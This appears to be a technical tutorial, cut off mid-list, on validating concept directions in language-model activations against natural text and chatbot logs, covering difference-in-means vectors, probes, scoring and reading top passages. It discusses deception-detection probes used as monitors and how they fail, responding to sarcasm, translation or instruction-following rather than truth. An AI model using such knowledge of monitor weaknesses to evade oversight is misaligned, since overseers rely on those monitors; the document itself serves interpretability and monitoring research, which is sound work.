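# Validating and auditing concept directions with activation statistics on natural text and real conversations

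## What a concept direction claims, and what natural text can test

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space that researchers claim corresponds to a named concept, such as desperation or deception. A company might monitor a "deception" direction while its assistant talks to users, and raise an alarm when activation along it rises. If the direction tracks sarcasm instead, the alarm will respond to sarcasm, and you can't tell this from the activations alone. One way to check is to measure activation along the direction on a natural corpus, meaning text that nobody wrote for the test (web pages, books, logged conversations with users), and compare the results with what a human reader finds in the text.

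### Activations, tokens and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a 100-token message produces 3,200 activations, each several thousand numbers long. Each activation is the sum of the vector the model first looks up for the token and everything the layers so far have added to it. Some of what they add comes from earlier tokens, so the activation at the last word of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence.

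An activation with *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space. The working assumption behind concept directions, usually called the linear representation hypothesis, is that some concepts correspond to straight lines through this space, and that the further an activation lies along a concept's line, the more of that concept is present.

### Two ways to make a direction

The simpler recipe is difference-in-means. A researcher collects texts that express the concept and contrast texts that don't, records the activations at one layer, averages each set, and subtracts:

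v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation on the concept texts and μ₋ the average on the contrast texts.

A "desperate" direction will serve as the running example. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built it for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write one-paragraph stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories per emotion. They averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and used the other emotions as the contrast:

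v = μ(desperate) − the average of μ(e) across the emotions e

Then they removed the main patterns of variation they found in emotionally neutral transcripts, because the readings sometimes changed for reasons unrelated to emotion.

The other recipe is to train a linear probe, a small classifier that takes an activation h and estimates the probability p that the concept is present. With logistic regression, the usual choice, the formula is

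p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is near 1 on the concept texts and near 0 on the contrast texts. The trained weights w are the direction.

Sometimes the two recipes agree. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cosines between them (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle) of 0.98 to 0.99 for compassion, but only 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the two classes of text overlapped more. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain how a gap can open. Suppose truth lies along one direction, and some unrelated feature lies along another that is not at right angles to it. The unrelated feature blurs the boundary between true and false statements, so logistic regression tilts away from it and ends up pointing somewhere other than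 truth. In the textbook case, where both classes have the same spread, the best separating direction is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

with Σ the covariance within each class, a table of how the activations vary together. So w can be the better detector while being a poorer picture of the concept itself.

Difference-in-means has its own weakness, which *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) points out. The method keeps every property that systematically differs between the two sets, including incidental ones. If the desperate stories happened to have shorter sentences than the rest, the "desperate" direction would also encode sentence length.

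A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Nobody chooses the concepts beforehand, so a researcher has to name each direction afterwards, usually by reading the text on which it is most active.

### Scores and steering

The score of an activation is how far it points along the direction. Two versions are common:

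dot product: v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d

cosine: v·h / (‖v‖ ‖h‖)

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. With v = (3, 4) and h = (10, 0), the dot product is 30 and the cosine is 0.6. Doubling h doubles the dot product and leaves the cosine where it was. Neither number has a built-in meaning. A cosine of 0.2 with "desperate" might be high or ordinary, and the only way to find out is to see what other text scores.

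Steering uses the same vector to write instead of read. While the model runs, a researcher adds the direction to its activations:

h′ = h + a‖h‖v̂

where v̂ is v rescaled to length 1 and a sets the strength. If the model uses the direction as a representation of desperation, its output should become more desperate as a grows.

The direction that best detects a concept usually differs from the one that best steers the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between the covariance-corrected one and the plain difference of means. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for detection differed from the best for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, with steering favouring the difference of means. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large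 Language Models*, found that logistic regression detected better and difference-in-means steered better for deception and high-stakes situations, but that the pattern reversed for sycophancy.

### Why passing a held-out test isn't enough

People who build a direction normally set some of the texts aside and check that the direction separates those too. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

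This test is easy to pass. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) built difference-in-means directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts from model-written stories. With only eight stories per side, the median AUROC on held-out stories was already 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model. But two directions for the same concept, built from separate sets of stories of that size, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, so quite different vectors can pass the test. With 128 stories per side, the cosine rose above 0.9. A smaller gap remained between directions built from different writer models' stories. Directions from one writer's stories classified the other's almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of at least 0.993, but the two writers' directions had a cosine of about 0.87.

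Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short argument for why AUROC can't settle the matter. Let T be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it isn't, and let N be 1 or 0 for some nuisance, a property that is distinct from the concept but may travel with it. Compare two scores:

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

Under s₂, every text with the concept scores at least 1, and every text without it scores at most α, which is below 1. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, even though s₂ changes whenever the nuisance does.

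Trained probes show the same defect. Klein trained probes on restaurant reviews in which the sentiment about the food matched the sentiment about the service 90% of the time. For "service" probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one, rewriting only the food part of a review moved the score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service in one of the two models. First-person wording is a more worrying case because it is almost unrelated to sentiment in Amazon reviews (66% of negative reviews and 68% of positive ones use it). But when Klein's training sample tied the two together, adding or removing a first-person reference shifted the sentiment score of equally accurate probes by 11% to 22% of the distance between positive and negative reviews in that same model. With a balanced training sample, the net shift mostly went away. Probes can therefore pick up correlations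 from their training set even when those correlations don't hold elsewhere.

People usually build directions from synthetic stories or contrast prompts, where genre, wording and length can easily line up with the label by accident. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) put eight earlier probes for truth or deception through three tests that separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. In one test, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, but the true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction and the false one, "[11]", follows it. All eight probes failed at least one test, and many were tracking obedience to instructions, or how likely the answer was, rather than truth. The position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) adds that existing deception probes often gave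 false alarms on sarcasm and on deceptive lines that the model was only translating.

When a single model writes all the contrast texts, the direction measures that model's version of the concept. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own data.

### What natural text could reveal about "desperate"

These points apply to the "desperate" direction, which comes from short third-person fiction written by the model under study. Sofroniew and colleagues think their directions probably still carry some confounds from the stories. Scherbakov and colleagues support this view by noting that the stories for different emotions were written independently, so topic and narrative style can differ along with the emotion. They add that removing neutral patterns reduces the confounding but doesn't eliminate it.

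Natural text contains the cases that the stories leave out. Examples are a forum post stating flatly that the writer's savings are gone and the landlord wants them out by Friday, a shop's announcement that its sale ends in two hours, and a newspaper report of an insolvency. Only the forum post should score high on a desperation direction. The direction may not separate them this way, because it makes the model more likely to produce "urgent" and "bankrupt" as well as "desperate". If the sale and the insolvency scored highest, "urgency" or "money trouble" would be a better name for the direction. If the top passages were all fiction, including cheerful fiction, the direction would be tracking genre. If the forum post scored no higher than a recipe, the direction would be missing desperation that isn't expressed in the style of a short story.

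Real transcripts also contain cases that nobody thought to put in a contrast set. Sofroniew and colleagues saw the "desperate" reading rise during a coding session when the assistant noted how much of its token budget (the amount of text it may process) it had used. Someone has to decide whether the concept of desperation covers such a case before counting errors.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a reader reads 10,000 passages and finds desperation in 100 of them, and the direction flags every passage that scores above some threshold. The counts below are invented for illustration.

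| | Desperation present | Desperation absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of passages that contain the concept, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of those passages that the direction flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of passages without the concept that the direction flags, 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged passages that contain the concept, 80 of 278, or about 29%.

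So if a direction has 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate, about seven in ten of its flags are wrong, because desperate text is rare. Contrast sets are usually balanced, and on a test set where half the texts are desperate, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 98%. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on prevalence. Even when computed from the flags alone, with ties counted as half, the AUROC in this example is 0.89.

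### Five claims in one

The claim that a direction "represents desperation" may mean any of five things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that the direction responds to desperation, so passages containing desperation tend to score higher than passages without it. A corpus scan tests this directly. Scherbakov and colleagues ran such a scan on 128,000 real chat exchanges and 128,000 stretches of web text. In each of three model families, all 1,036 of their concept pairs met the low but useful bar of having at least one natural example confirmed by a judge model.

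A stronger claim is that the direction responds to little besides its concept. Precision and the false positive rate measure this. A scan can easily refute the claim, for example by turning up a page of high-scoring shop notices, but confirming it is harder. If desperate people in the corpus nearly always write in the first person, ordinary scanning can't show whether the direction responds to desperation or to the word "I". Klein's remedy is to change only the nuisance feature in a text and score it again, which works only for nuisance features that someone has thought of.

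Another claim is that the direction has high recall, meaning it misses few cases. Reading the highest-scoring passages can't support this claim, because the missed cases have lower scores. A scan can test it only if someone labels a sample from the whole range of scores, or finds desperate passages some other way and checks their scores.

The claim that a direction affects behaviour is causal, so testing it requires an intervention such as steering; scoring text can't establish it. Marks and Tegmark compared directions that classified true and false statements about equally well. In one experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, adding the difference-in-means direction moved the model's true/false output on false statements 77% of the way to its output on true ones, compared with 13% for the logistic-regression direction. A direction used as an alarm doesn't strictly need to affect behaviour, because it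 can reliably indicate something without causing it.

The last claim is that the direction will keep working in deployment, where users write differently from web authors and developers keep updating the model. A single scan covers only one model and one corpus. Repeating it on new conversations and after each update can show that the scores have changed. But a rise in the average "desperate" score could mean that more users are desperate, that the assistant has changed, or that the direction no longer measures what it used to. Distinguishing between these explanations requires new labels as well as new scores.

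## Choosing the text and computing the scores

A corpus scan scores each passage and ranks the passages by score. The ranking depends heavily on choices the researcher makes before reading any passages: which corpus to use, how to prepare its text for the model, how to score each token, and how to combine the token scores into one number per passage.

### The main corpora

Three widely used corpora contain published text. *The Pile* (2021) introduced an English collection from 22 sources, and general web pages make up only 18% of it. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) lists Enron emails, Ubuntu technical-support chats and the Books3 collection among the sources. OpenWebText, which Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues released in 2019, consists of web pages that Reddit users linked to. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a collection of out-of-copyright and openly licensed text, built with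 help from the French Ministry of Culture, Wikimedia and others.

Two more corpora are logs of people talking to chatbots. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) contains conversations from a free website where visitors could chat with one model or compare two side by side. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024) contains conversations with OpenAI's models from people who were given free access if they agreed to have their chats published.

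| Corpus | Size | Dates | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 825 GiB | paper 2021 | English only |
| OpenWebText | about 8 million pages | release 2019 | pages that Reddit users chose to share |
| Common Corpus | about 2 trillion tokens | paper 2025 | lacks most books and journalism still in copyright |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 conversations | April–August 2023 | hobbyists testing models; about half the chats are with one small model |
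| WildChat | 1,039,785 conversations | April 2023–May 2024 | heavy users, fiction, automated prompts; 76% of chats use GPT-3.5 |

For the emotion directions, including "desperate", Sofroniew and colleagues scanned Common Corpus, parts of the Pile, LMSYS-Chat-1M and another set of assistant conversations. Scherbakov and colleagues used LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenWebText. Combining chat with published text is sensible because a direction can work on one but not the other.

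The assistants in both chat logs are old models. Vicuna-13B, a small open model that the LMSYS website offered by default, accounts for 490,712 of that corpus's conversations, and GPT-4 for only 7,304. When a newer model processes these logs, its activations on the assistant's turns are responses to another model's words. This matters a lot for a direction meant to track the assistant's own behaviour, such as deception, but little for finding desperate users.

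One remedy is to keep the users' prompts and have the model under study write new replies. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, did this with newer models for 2,000 WildChat conversations. They used only conversations with a single user message, because a second message would be reacting to the old reply and they couldn't assume that simulated users would behave like real ones. In their English sample of 100,000 conversations, 63% had one user message, so this remedy leaves out more than a third of the conversations, including all the long ones. They also mention ShareChat, a newer corpus that runs to October 2025.

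The users in LMSYS-Chat-1M are also unusual. Zheng and colleagues say that most were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) adds that these sessions tend to open with adversarial and explicit prompts. The dataset is therefore good for finding examples of manipulation, but poor for estimating how often ordinary customers attempt it.

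WildChat has a similar problem with heavy users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later, larger release of WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's most active users. Even among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Copilot's.

Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that 34% of the English conversations in the original WildChat involved generating fiction, and that 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of those conversations. When they kept one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell to 7.1%. If a third of the "desperate" direction's top passages in WildChat are fiction, that is no sign that the direction tracks genre, because about a third of the corpus is fiction.

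### Removing duplicates and holding text out

Many conversations in these logs come from scripts that send the same prompt thousands of times with a different ending each time. Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation templated if at least 100 conversations shared its first 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which made up 39% of the larger WildChat release. The most common template, with 200,698 conversations, is an instruction to play a chat-group member called Zexy and use emoji "to be more playful". If a "playfulness" direction responded to that instruction, copies of this one prompt could fill the list of top passages.

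Most of the surge came after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson analysed only earlier conversations. The original WildChat ends before then, but *WildVis* (2024) still found a distinct cluster of requests for Midjourney image prompts in it. Zheng and colleagues found that two of the 20 topic clusters in a sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M contained many prompts with the same template. The Pile's standard mix also includes some sources more than once, which raises its effective size from 825 to 1,254 GiB.

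In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) grouped WildChat prompts by the first 100 characters of the user's text, ignoring differences in spacing, and kept at most five from each group. This catches templates with a fixed opening but misses templates that begin with the part that changes. Comparing whole passages for shared phrases would catch more templates but take more computation.

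Deduplication also changes how often each kind of text appears in the corpus. Zheng and colleagues kept repeated prompts so that their data would reflect what their website received. A deduplicated corpus is better for finding varied examples of a concept. To estimate how often a monitor would raise an alarm, the researcher should record how many copies each group of duplicates had and weight the group by that number.

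The researcher should also divide the corpus into three parts before looking at any results. The first is for calibration, which means computing averages and choosing layers and formulas. The second is for reading top passages and forming ideas about what the direction tracks. The third stays untouched until the researcher estimates errors.

Chat logs should be split by user, because people repeat themselves. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users and found that people settled into habitual phrasings within a few sessions. If one user's chats fall on both sides of the split, a direction that responds to that user's phrasing will look better than it is. For the same reason, all copies of a template should go on the same side.

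WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled version of their IP address, and one person may have several addresses. Gupta and colleagues merged 12,947 addresses into 10,082 estimated users by grouping addresses in the same state that sent similar prompts. LMSYS-Chat-1M has less information about its users, so the practical substitute is to keep similar prompts together.

### Feeding the text to the model

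A base model is trained only to continue text. A chat model is trained further to reply as an assistant, and it normally receives conversations in a template, with special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Scherbakov and colleagues matched both the models and the directions to the type of text. They ran web pages through base models as plain text, using directions built from plain stories. They ran conversations through chat models with the template, using directions built from stories presented as an assistant's replies.

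The format has a modest effect on most directions. When Scherbakov and colleagues built the same directions from the same stories in five formats, the two most different formats gave vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.92, depending on the model. One of those formats used the base model and the other the chat model, so format wasn't the only difference. Directions for emotional and moral contrasts, such as comforting and tormenting, changed least, while directions for how a response is presented, such as verbosity or whether the assistant mentions its training, changed most. Matching formats is therefore more important when testing a "verbosity" direction than a "desperate" one.

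It's better to compute separate scores for the user's and the assistant's tokens, and use the one that matches the claim. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions reflect whichever emotion is relevant at the current token, and don't by themselves track how a particular speaker feels. In one test, they gave the model twelve user messages, including one about an eviction notice, and took readings at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. All twelve messages raised the "loving" reading, which fits an assistant about to respond with sympathy. An average over the whole conversation would mix the user's distress with the assistant's sympathy.

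A software agent's conversation also contains text that neither party wrote, such as error messages. When Scherbakov and colleagues followed coding agents through a task, they counted only tokens the model generated, leaving out the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and tool output.

The passage score should exclude template markers and padding (filler that makes passages in a batch equally long), because they appear in every conversation and carry no information about its content. Scherbakov and colleagues excluded them in their corpus scans. A marker can still be useful as a separate measuring point. To see how jailbreak prompts change a model's internal state, the same researchers measured the activation at the last special token before the reply, when the model has processed the whole request.

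Cutting passages short can also remove the text that expresses the concept. Scherbakov and colleagues dropped texts shorter than 8 tokens and kept at most 256 tokens from each turn or web passage. The average user message is about 70 tokens long in LMSYS-Chat-1M but 296 in WildChat, so the same limit would remove much more of WildChat's text. If a user pasted in a long letter and then wrote about being desperate, the score would cover only the letter.

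### Scoring each token

The dot product and the cosine can rank the same two tokens in opposite orders. Suppose the direction has length 1, and compare these activations:

| | Dot product | Length of activation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 20 | 100 | 20 / 100 = 0.2 |
| Token B | 8 | 10 | 8 / 10 = 0.8 |

A has the higher dot product because its activation extends further along the direction. B has the higher cosine because its activation points mostly along the direction, while most of A's points elsewhere.

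Neither the dot product nor cosine is right for every purpose. Most current language models rescale each activation to a standard size before the next layer uses it, which favors cosine, but a small random fluctuation can give a very short activation a high cosine. Scherbakov and colleagues used cosine for their corpus scans. Sofroniew and colleagues used projections, which are dot products, for their corpus scans and cosine for their twelve test messages. Computing both scores adds almost no computation, and if they produce very different lists of top passages, the lengths of the activations may explain why.

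#### Very large values

In many models, the first token of the input has a much longer activation vector than the rest, and a punctuation mark or line break sometimes does too. Suppose ordinary activations have length 10, the first token's has length 1,000, and each token's score is the dot product of its activation with a unit-length concept direction. A cosine of 0.05 gives the first token a score of 50, while an ordinary token can't score above 10 even if its activation points exactly along the direction. If each passage's score is its highest token score, the first token will decide the ranking. Leaving out the first token and checking the longest remaining activations usually solves this.

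A single dimension can cause similar trouble at every token. Take the direction v = (1, 0, 0.05), where the first number stands for the concept and the small third number is an accident of the training texts. For the activation (3, 4, 100), the dot product is

3×1 + 4×0 + 100×0.05 = 3 + 0 + 5 = 8

so the accidental part contributes more than the concept does. Switching to cosine doesn't fix this. If the third number in v were exactly 0, the dot product would be 3 and free of the accident, but the activation's length would still be about 100, almost all of it from the large dimension. The cosine would be 0.03, against 0.6 without that dimension. A useful check is to list the products vᵢhᵢ for some high-scoring tokens. If one or two dimensions supply most of the total, the researcher can remove them and see whether the ranking survives.

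#### Centring

Activations share a large common offset from zero. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) proposed subtracting it. They averaged GPT-2 XL's activations on fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, and identified the words each average vector pointed towards most strongly. Without centring, all three genres gave the same five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted the average over general training text, the fantasy vector gave "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

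A difference-in-means direction has already lost the offset, because it cancels in the subtraction. The activations being scored still contain it. With m as the average activation on a reference corpus, the centred dot product is

v·(h − m) = v·h − v·m

The last term is the same for every token, so centring shifts all the scores equally and doesn't change their order. It can change rankings by cosine, though, because it also changes the activation's length. For example, if m = (10, 0), v = (0, 1) and h = (11, 1), centring changes the activation to (1, 1) and raises its cosine with v from 0.09 to 0.71. The reference average should come from the same layer, format and speaker as the text being scored, since chat and web text may have different offsets.

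A direction's meaning also depends on what the researcher subtracts when building it. Sofroniew and colleagues subtract an average over emotions. Scherbakov and colleagues object that most of those emotions are negative, so a "calm" vector built this way mostly separates positive from negative feeling rather than calm from anxiety. They avoid this by subtracting a named opposite instead.

#### Removing what varies in neutral text

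Centring removes only a constant. To identify the patterns of variation in their emotionally neutral transcripts, Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis. This finds the direction u₁ along which the activations vary most, then the direction u₂ at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. They kept the first k directions, enough to explain 50% of the variance, and removed them from each emotion vector:

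v′ = v − (v·u₁)u₁ − (v·u₂)u₂ − … − (v·uₖ)uₖ

If v = (3, 4) and the only neutral component is u₁ = (1, 0), for instance, the cleaned direction is (0, 4).

Removing the neutral components from the direction gives the same dot products as removing them from every activation. It doesn't give the same cosines, because neutral components left in an activation still add to its length. Sofroniew and colleagues report that removing the components smoothed out some of the jumps from one token to the next, and that their qualitative findings also held without this step.

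The number of components removed to meet the 50% threshold can vary widely. If one oversized dimension accounts for half the variance, the procedure may remove only one component and leave all the subtler patterns in place. If the neutral text contains many deadlines and overdue invoices, removing its main components could also weaken a "desperate" direction's response to real money trouble. Running the scan with and without this step shows how much it affects the results.

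### From token scores to a passage score

The simplest ways to combine token scores are to take their mean or their maximum. Compare two ten-token passages:

| | Token scores | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | one 5 and nine 0s | 0.5 | 5 |
| Passage B | ten 1s | 1 | 1 |

The mean ranks B first and the maximum ranks A first. The mean suits concepts that run through a whole text, such as formality, while the maximum suits brief events, such as one desperate sentence in a long message about something else. The maximum also picks up accidental spikes, which are more common in longer passages. If each token had an independent 1% chance of an accidental high score, a ten-token passage would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a 256-token passage about a 92% chance. The problem is worse for very long inputs, which need separate treatment.

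Scherbakov and colleagues chose a formula between the two. For each passage they took quantiles of the token cosines, where q₀.₉₀, for example, is the value that 90% of the tokens don't exceed, and added them with weights:

s = q₀.₇₅ + 1.5 q₀.₉₀ + 2 q₀.₉₅ + 2.5 q₀.₉₉

The opposite concept gets its score from the other end of the range:

s_opposite = −(q₀.₂₅ + 1.5 q₀.₁₀ + 2 q₀.₀₅ + 2.5 q₀.₀₁)

The formula is meant to find texts that contain a short, relevant stretch, even when most of the text is about something else. With the usual linear interpolation between neighbouring values, passage A has upper quantiles of 0, 0.5, 2.75 and 4.55, so it scores about 17.6, while passage B scores 7. The formula therefore ranks short passages much as their maximum value would.

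With the same interpolation, a single high token has no effect in passages of 101 tokens or more, because even q₀.₉₉ then falls below the top score. In a 256-token passage, the two highest tokens have no effect. This protects the score against isolated spikes, but it also misses concepts that show up in only one or two tokens of a long passage. Scherbakov and colleagues say they calibrated the weights empirically, so there is no reason to expect them to be best for another model or corpus.

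They then computed this score at every layer in the middle third of the model, kept the highest value, and retained the top 128 texts for each end of each direction. If cosines are higher at one layer for all text, that layer will supply most of these highest values, whether or not it represents the concept best.

### Putting directions on the same scale

Ranking passages on a single direction at a single layer doesn't require a common scale, since adding a constant to every score leaves the order unchanged. Comparing directions does. A passage with a cosine of 0.10 on "desperate" and 0.15 on "calm" may look calm. But suppose that in the reference corpus "desperate" cosines average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and "calm" cosines average 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standardised score, or z-score, is

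z = (score − average) / standard deviation

which gives 2.5 for "desperate" and 0.6 for "calm". The passage is unusually high on desperation and ordinary on calm. The same calculation makes layers comparable before anyone takes the highest value across them.

The average and standard deviation must come from the same kind of score as the one being standardised. If they are computed from single tokens, they can't be used to standardise a passage's maximum, which is nearly always higher than a typical token's score. They also depend on the choice of reference text. In the coding-agent study, Scherbakov and colleagues standardised each agent's readings against the rest of the same episode. A z-score of 2 there means "high for this episode", so an agent with high readings throughout would look the same as one with low readings throughout.

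The same z-score can be rarer on one direction than on another, because some directions have far more extreme values. Percentiles are easier to interpret because a passage at the 99.9th percentile scores higher than 999 in 1,000 reference passages, whatever the shape of the distribution. With either method, a monitoring team should save the reference figures with the direction and keep them fixed. If the team recalculated them from each new week of conversations, the average z-score would be zero every week, even if desperation had doubled.

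## Reading the top-scoring passages

Once every passage has a score, a researcher can read the highest-scoring ones and check whether they express the concept. For the "desperate" direction, the researcher would check whether these passages are about people in desperate situations or something else, such as the last day of a sale.

In the early 2010s, researchers used this method to study image-recognition networks. They searched large photo collections for the pictures that most strongly activated one unit of a network. If those pictures were all dog faces, they concluded that the unit detected dog faces. Other researchers later used text to do the same for the neurons of language models, and then for the directions that sparse autoencoders find. In that work, researchers usually chose a name by looking at the top examples. A concept direction already has a name before anyone looks at the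 corpus, so its top passages can show that the name is wrong.

### The procedure

The researcher should write down what counts as a match before seeing any passages. A definition for "desperate" might be "someone urgently needs a way out of a bad situation and has almost no options left". The definition should also settle borderline cases, such as a newspaper report about desperate people or a joke about being desperate for coffee. Without a written definition, it's easy to stretch the concept to fit whatever turns up. Scherbakov and colleagues had a one- or two-sentence definition for every pair of concepts, because they had used the same text to instruct the writer models on what stories to produce. For genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking, the distinction is "whether one actually solves the problem or just appears to".

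Next, the researcher ranks the passages and keeps one from each group of near-copies. Suppose the researcher mixes the top 100 remaining passages with 100 random ones of similar length from the same corpus. A reader who can't see the scores or which set each passage came from then labels each one as a match, a non-match or unclear. If 70 of the top passages and 2 of the random ones match, the top-scoring passages do tend to be desperate text. If 70 of the top passages and 60 of the random ones match, either desperation is common in the corpus or the reader applies the label too readily, and the ranking has added little.

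The reader should label the passages before seeing which tokens produced each score, because highlighted tokens would reveal which passages scored highest. The highlights can then show that a passage matches for the wrong reason. For example, a desperate letter's score might come from the word "Friday".

The highlighting needs a fixed scale. In their corpus sweep, Sofroniew and colleagues highlighted tokens above the 90th percentile of the whole dataset, so the highlights can be compared across passages. When they displayed individual transcripts, they scaled the colours to the strongest emotion readings in each one, so the colours show changes over a conversation but can't be compared between transcripts.

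A highlighted comma or full stop may be meaningful. In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found that from the early layers onward, punctuation separated concepts from their opposites more cleanly than ordinary words did. In the middle layers, a token's score was also related to the words before it. A high score on a full stop may therefore reflect the whole sentence, so it is worth reading the preceding text before dismissing the score.

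The lowest-scoring passages are worth reading too. If a direction was built from two opposites, such as honesty and deception, these passages should express the second concept. The "desperate" direction has no single opposite, because Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted an average over all the emotions. Its lowest-scoring passages might express contentment, since the direction makes words such as "pleased" and "enjoying" less likely. If they were all computer code, the direction would also be separating prose from code, and its average would fall whenever users asked more programming questions.

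### The emotion directions

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories used to derive the 171 emotion directions, with 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics. The prompt banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue, physical sensations and circumstances. All the emotions shared the same topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, so the starting topic could not distinguish one emotion from another. Sofroniew and colleagues read ten random stories for each of 30 emotions to check that the feeling came through.

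Some stock details still got into the stories. In the published samples, nervous, guilty and desperate characters all wipe their hands on their jeans. The directions for these emotions could therefore respond to sweaty palms, in which case some top passages would mention them but have nothing to do with the named emotion. On the original stories, though, the directions were generally most active where the text expressed the emotion or gave grounds for inferring it, which is some evidence that the problem isn't serious.

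In April 2026, the researchers reported their corpus sweep, which used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They published excerpts from the passages with the strongest readings and said they had confirmed that text illustrating an emotion scored high on its direction. They didn't report what share of the top passages expressed the named emotion, how many passages they had read, or what rule they had used to judge them. The excerpts show that the directions respond to the right emotions in text that wasn't written for the test, but equally good excerpts could come from a list in which only a third of the passages matched.

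Published examples can also differ from the typical top passage because researchers choose the interesting ones. Sofroniew and colleagues found that most of the strong readings in the highest-scoring transcripts from the model's training came from role-play that called for an emotion or from emotional material in the prompt. They printed less common examples, in which the reading seemed to reflect the assistant's own situation. The "frustrated" direction, for instance, was active when a program's interface didn't behave as the assistant expected.

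In the same study, reading the top passages changed the researchers' minds twice. The first case involved a probe meant to track a speaker's emotion even when the speaker wasn't expressing it. They trained it on five kinds of scenario, and on held-out examples it identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the scenario, compared with 7% for guessing. But on natural documents its readings were very low, and the top passages contained little recognisable emotion. The researchers concluded that the probe might have learned quirks of its training data, and they declined to treat it as a measure of hidden emotion.

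In the second case, the researchers built directions from dialogues in which a character felt one emotion and displayed another, hoping to capture the hidden feeling. But the top passages for "anger" included people saying they weren't angry in situations where they might well have been, so the researchers renamed these "emotion deflection" directions. The top passages for positive emotions were harder to interpret.

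Open-weight replications have not reported the missing match rate. *Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, measured its own 171 emotion directions on 5,000 samples from the Pile and 5,000 from LMSYS-Chat-1M. It reports which emotions had the highest readings in each corpus, but not whether the top passages for an emotion expressed it. The two rankings are almost identical, with "reflective" first, "lonely" second and "desperate" third in both. Loneliness and desperation are unlikely to be that prominent in both published text and chatbot conversations. A likelier explanation is the offset that all activations share, which can give some directions higher readings than others on any text.

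Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, used Llama 3.1 8B to repeat other parts of the study. None of the 11 checks was a corpus sweep. The closest one used 12 short messages that each implied an emotion without naming it. For nine of the messages, the intended emotion had the highest reading of the 12 candidates. The test used only messages written to evoke a particular emotion, so it can't show what else in natural text would score high.

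### The 1,036 concept pairs

In October 2026, Scherbakov and colleagues reported counts from six corpus scans, one for each combination of three model families and two corpora. From the 128,000 texts in each scan, they kept the 128 that scored highest for each of a pair's two opposed concepts, or the top 0.1% at each end.

They then prepared each text for a judge, the open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b, in these steps:

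1. Find the five tokens whose cosines with the direction are furthest from zero, whether positive or negative.
2. Extend each one by up to three tokens on both sides, and merge neighbouring stretches that point the same way.
3. Mark each stretch, or span, with the concept it points towards.
4. Show the judge the whole text, the marked spans, the names of both concepts and the definition.

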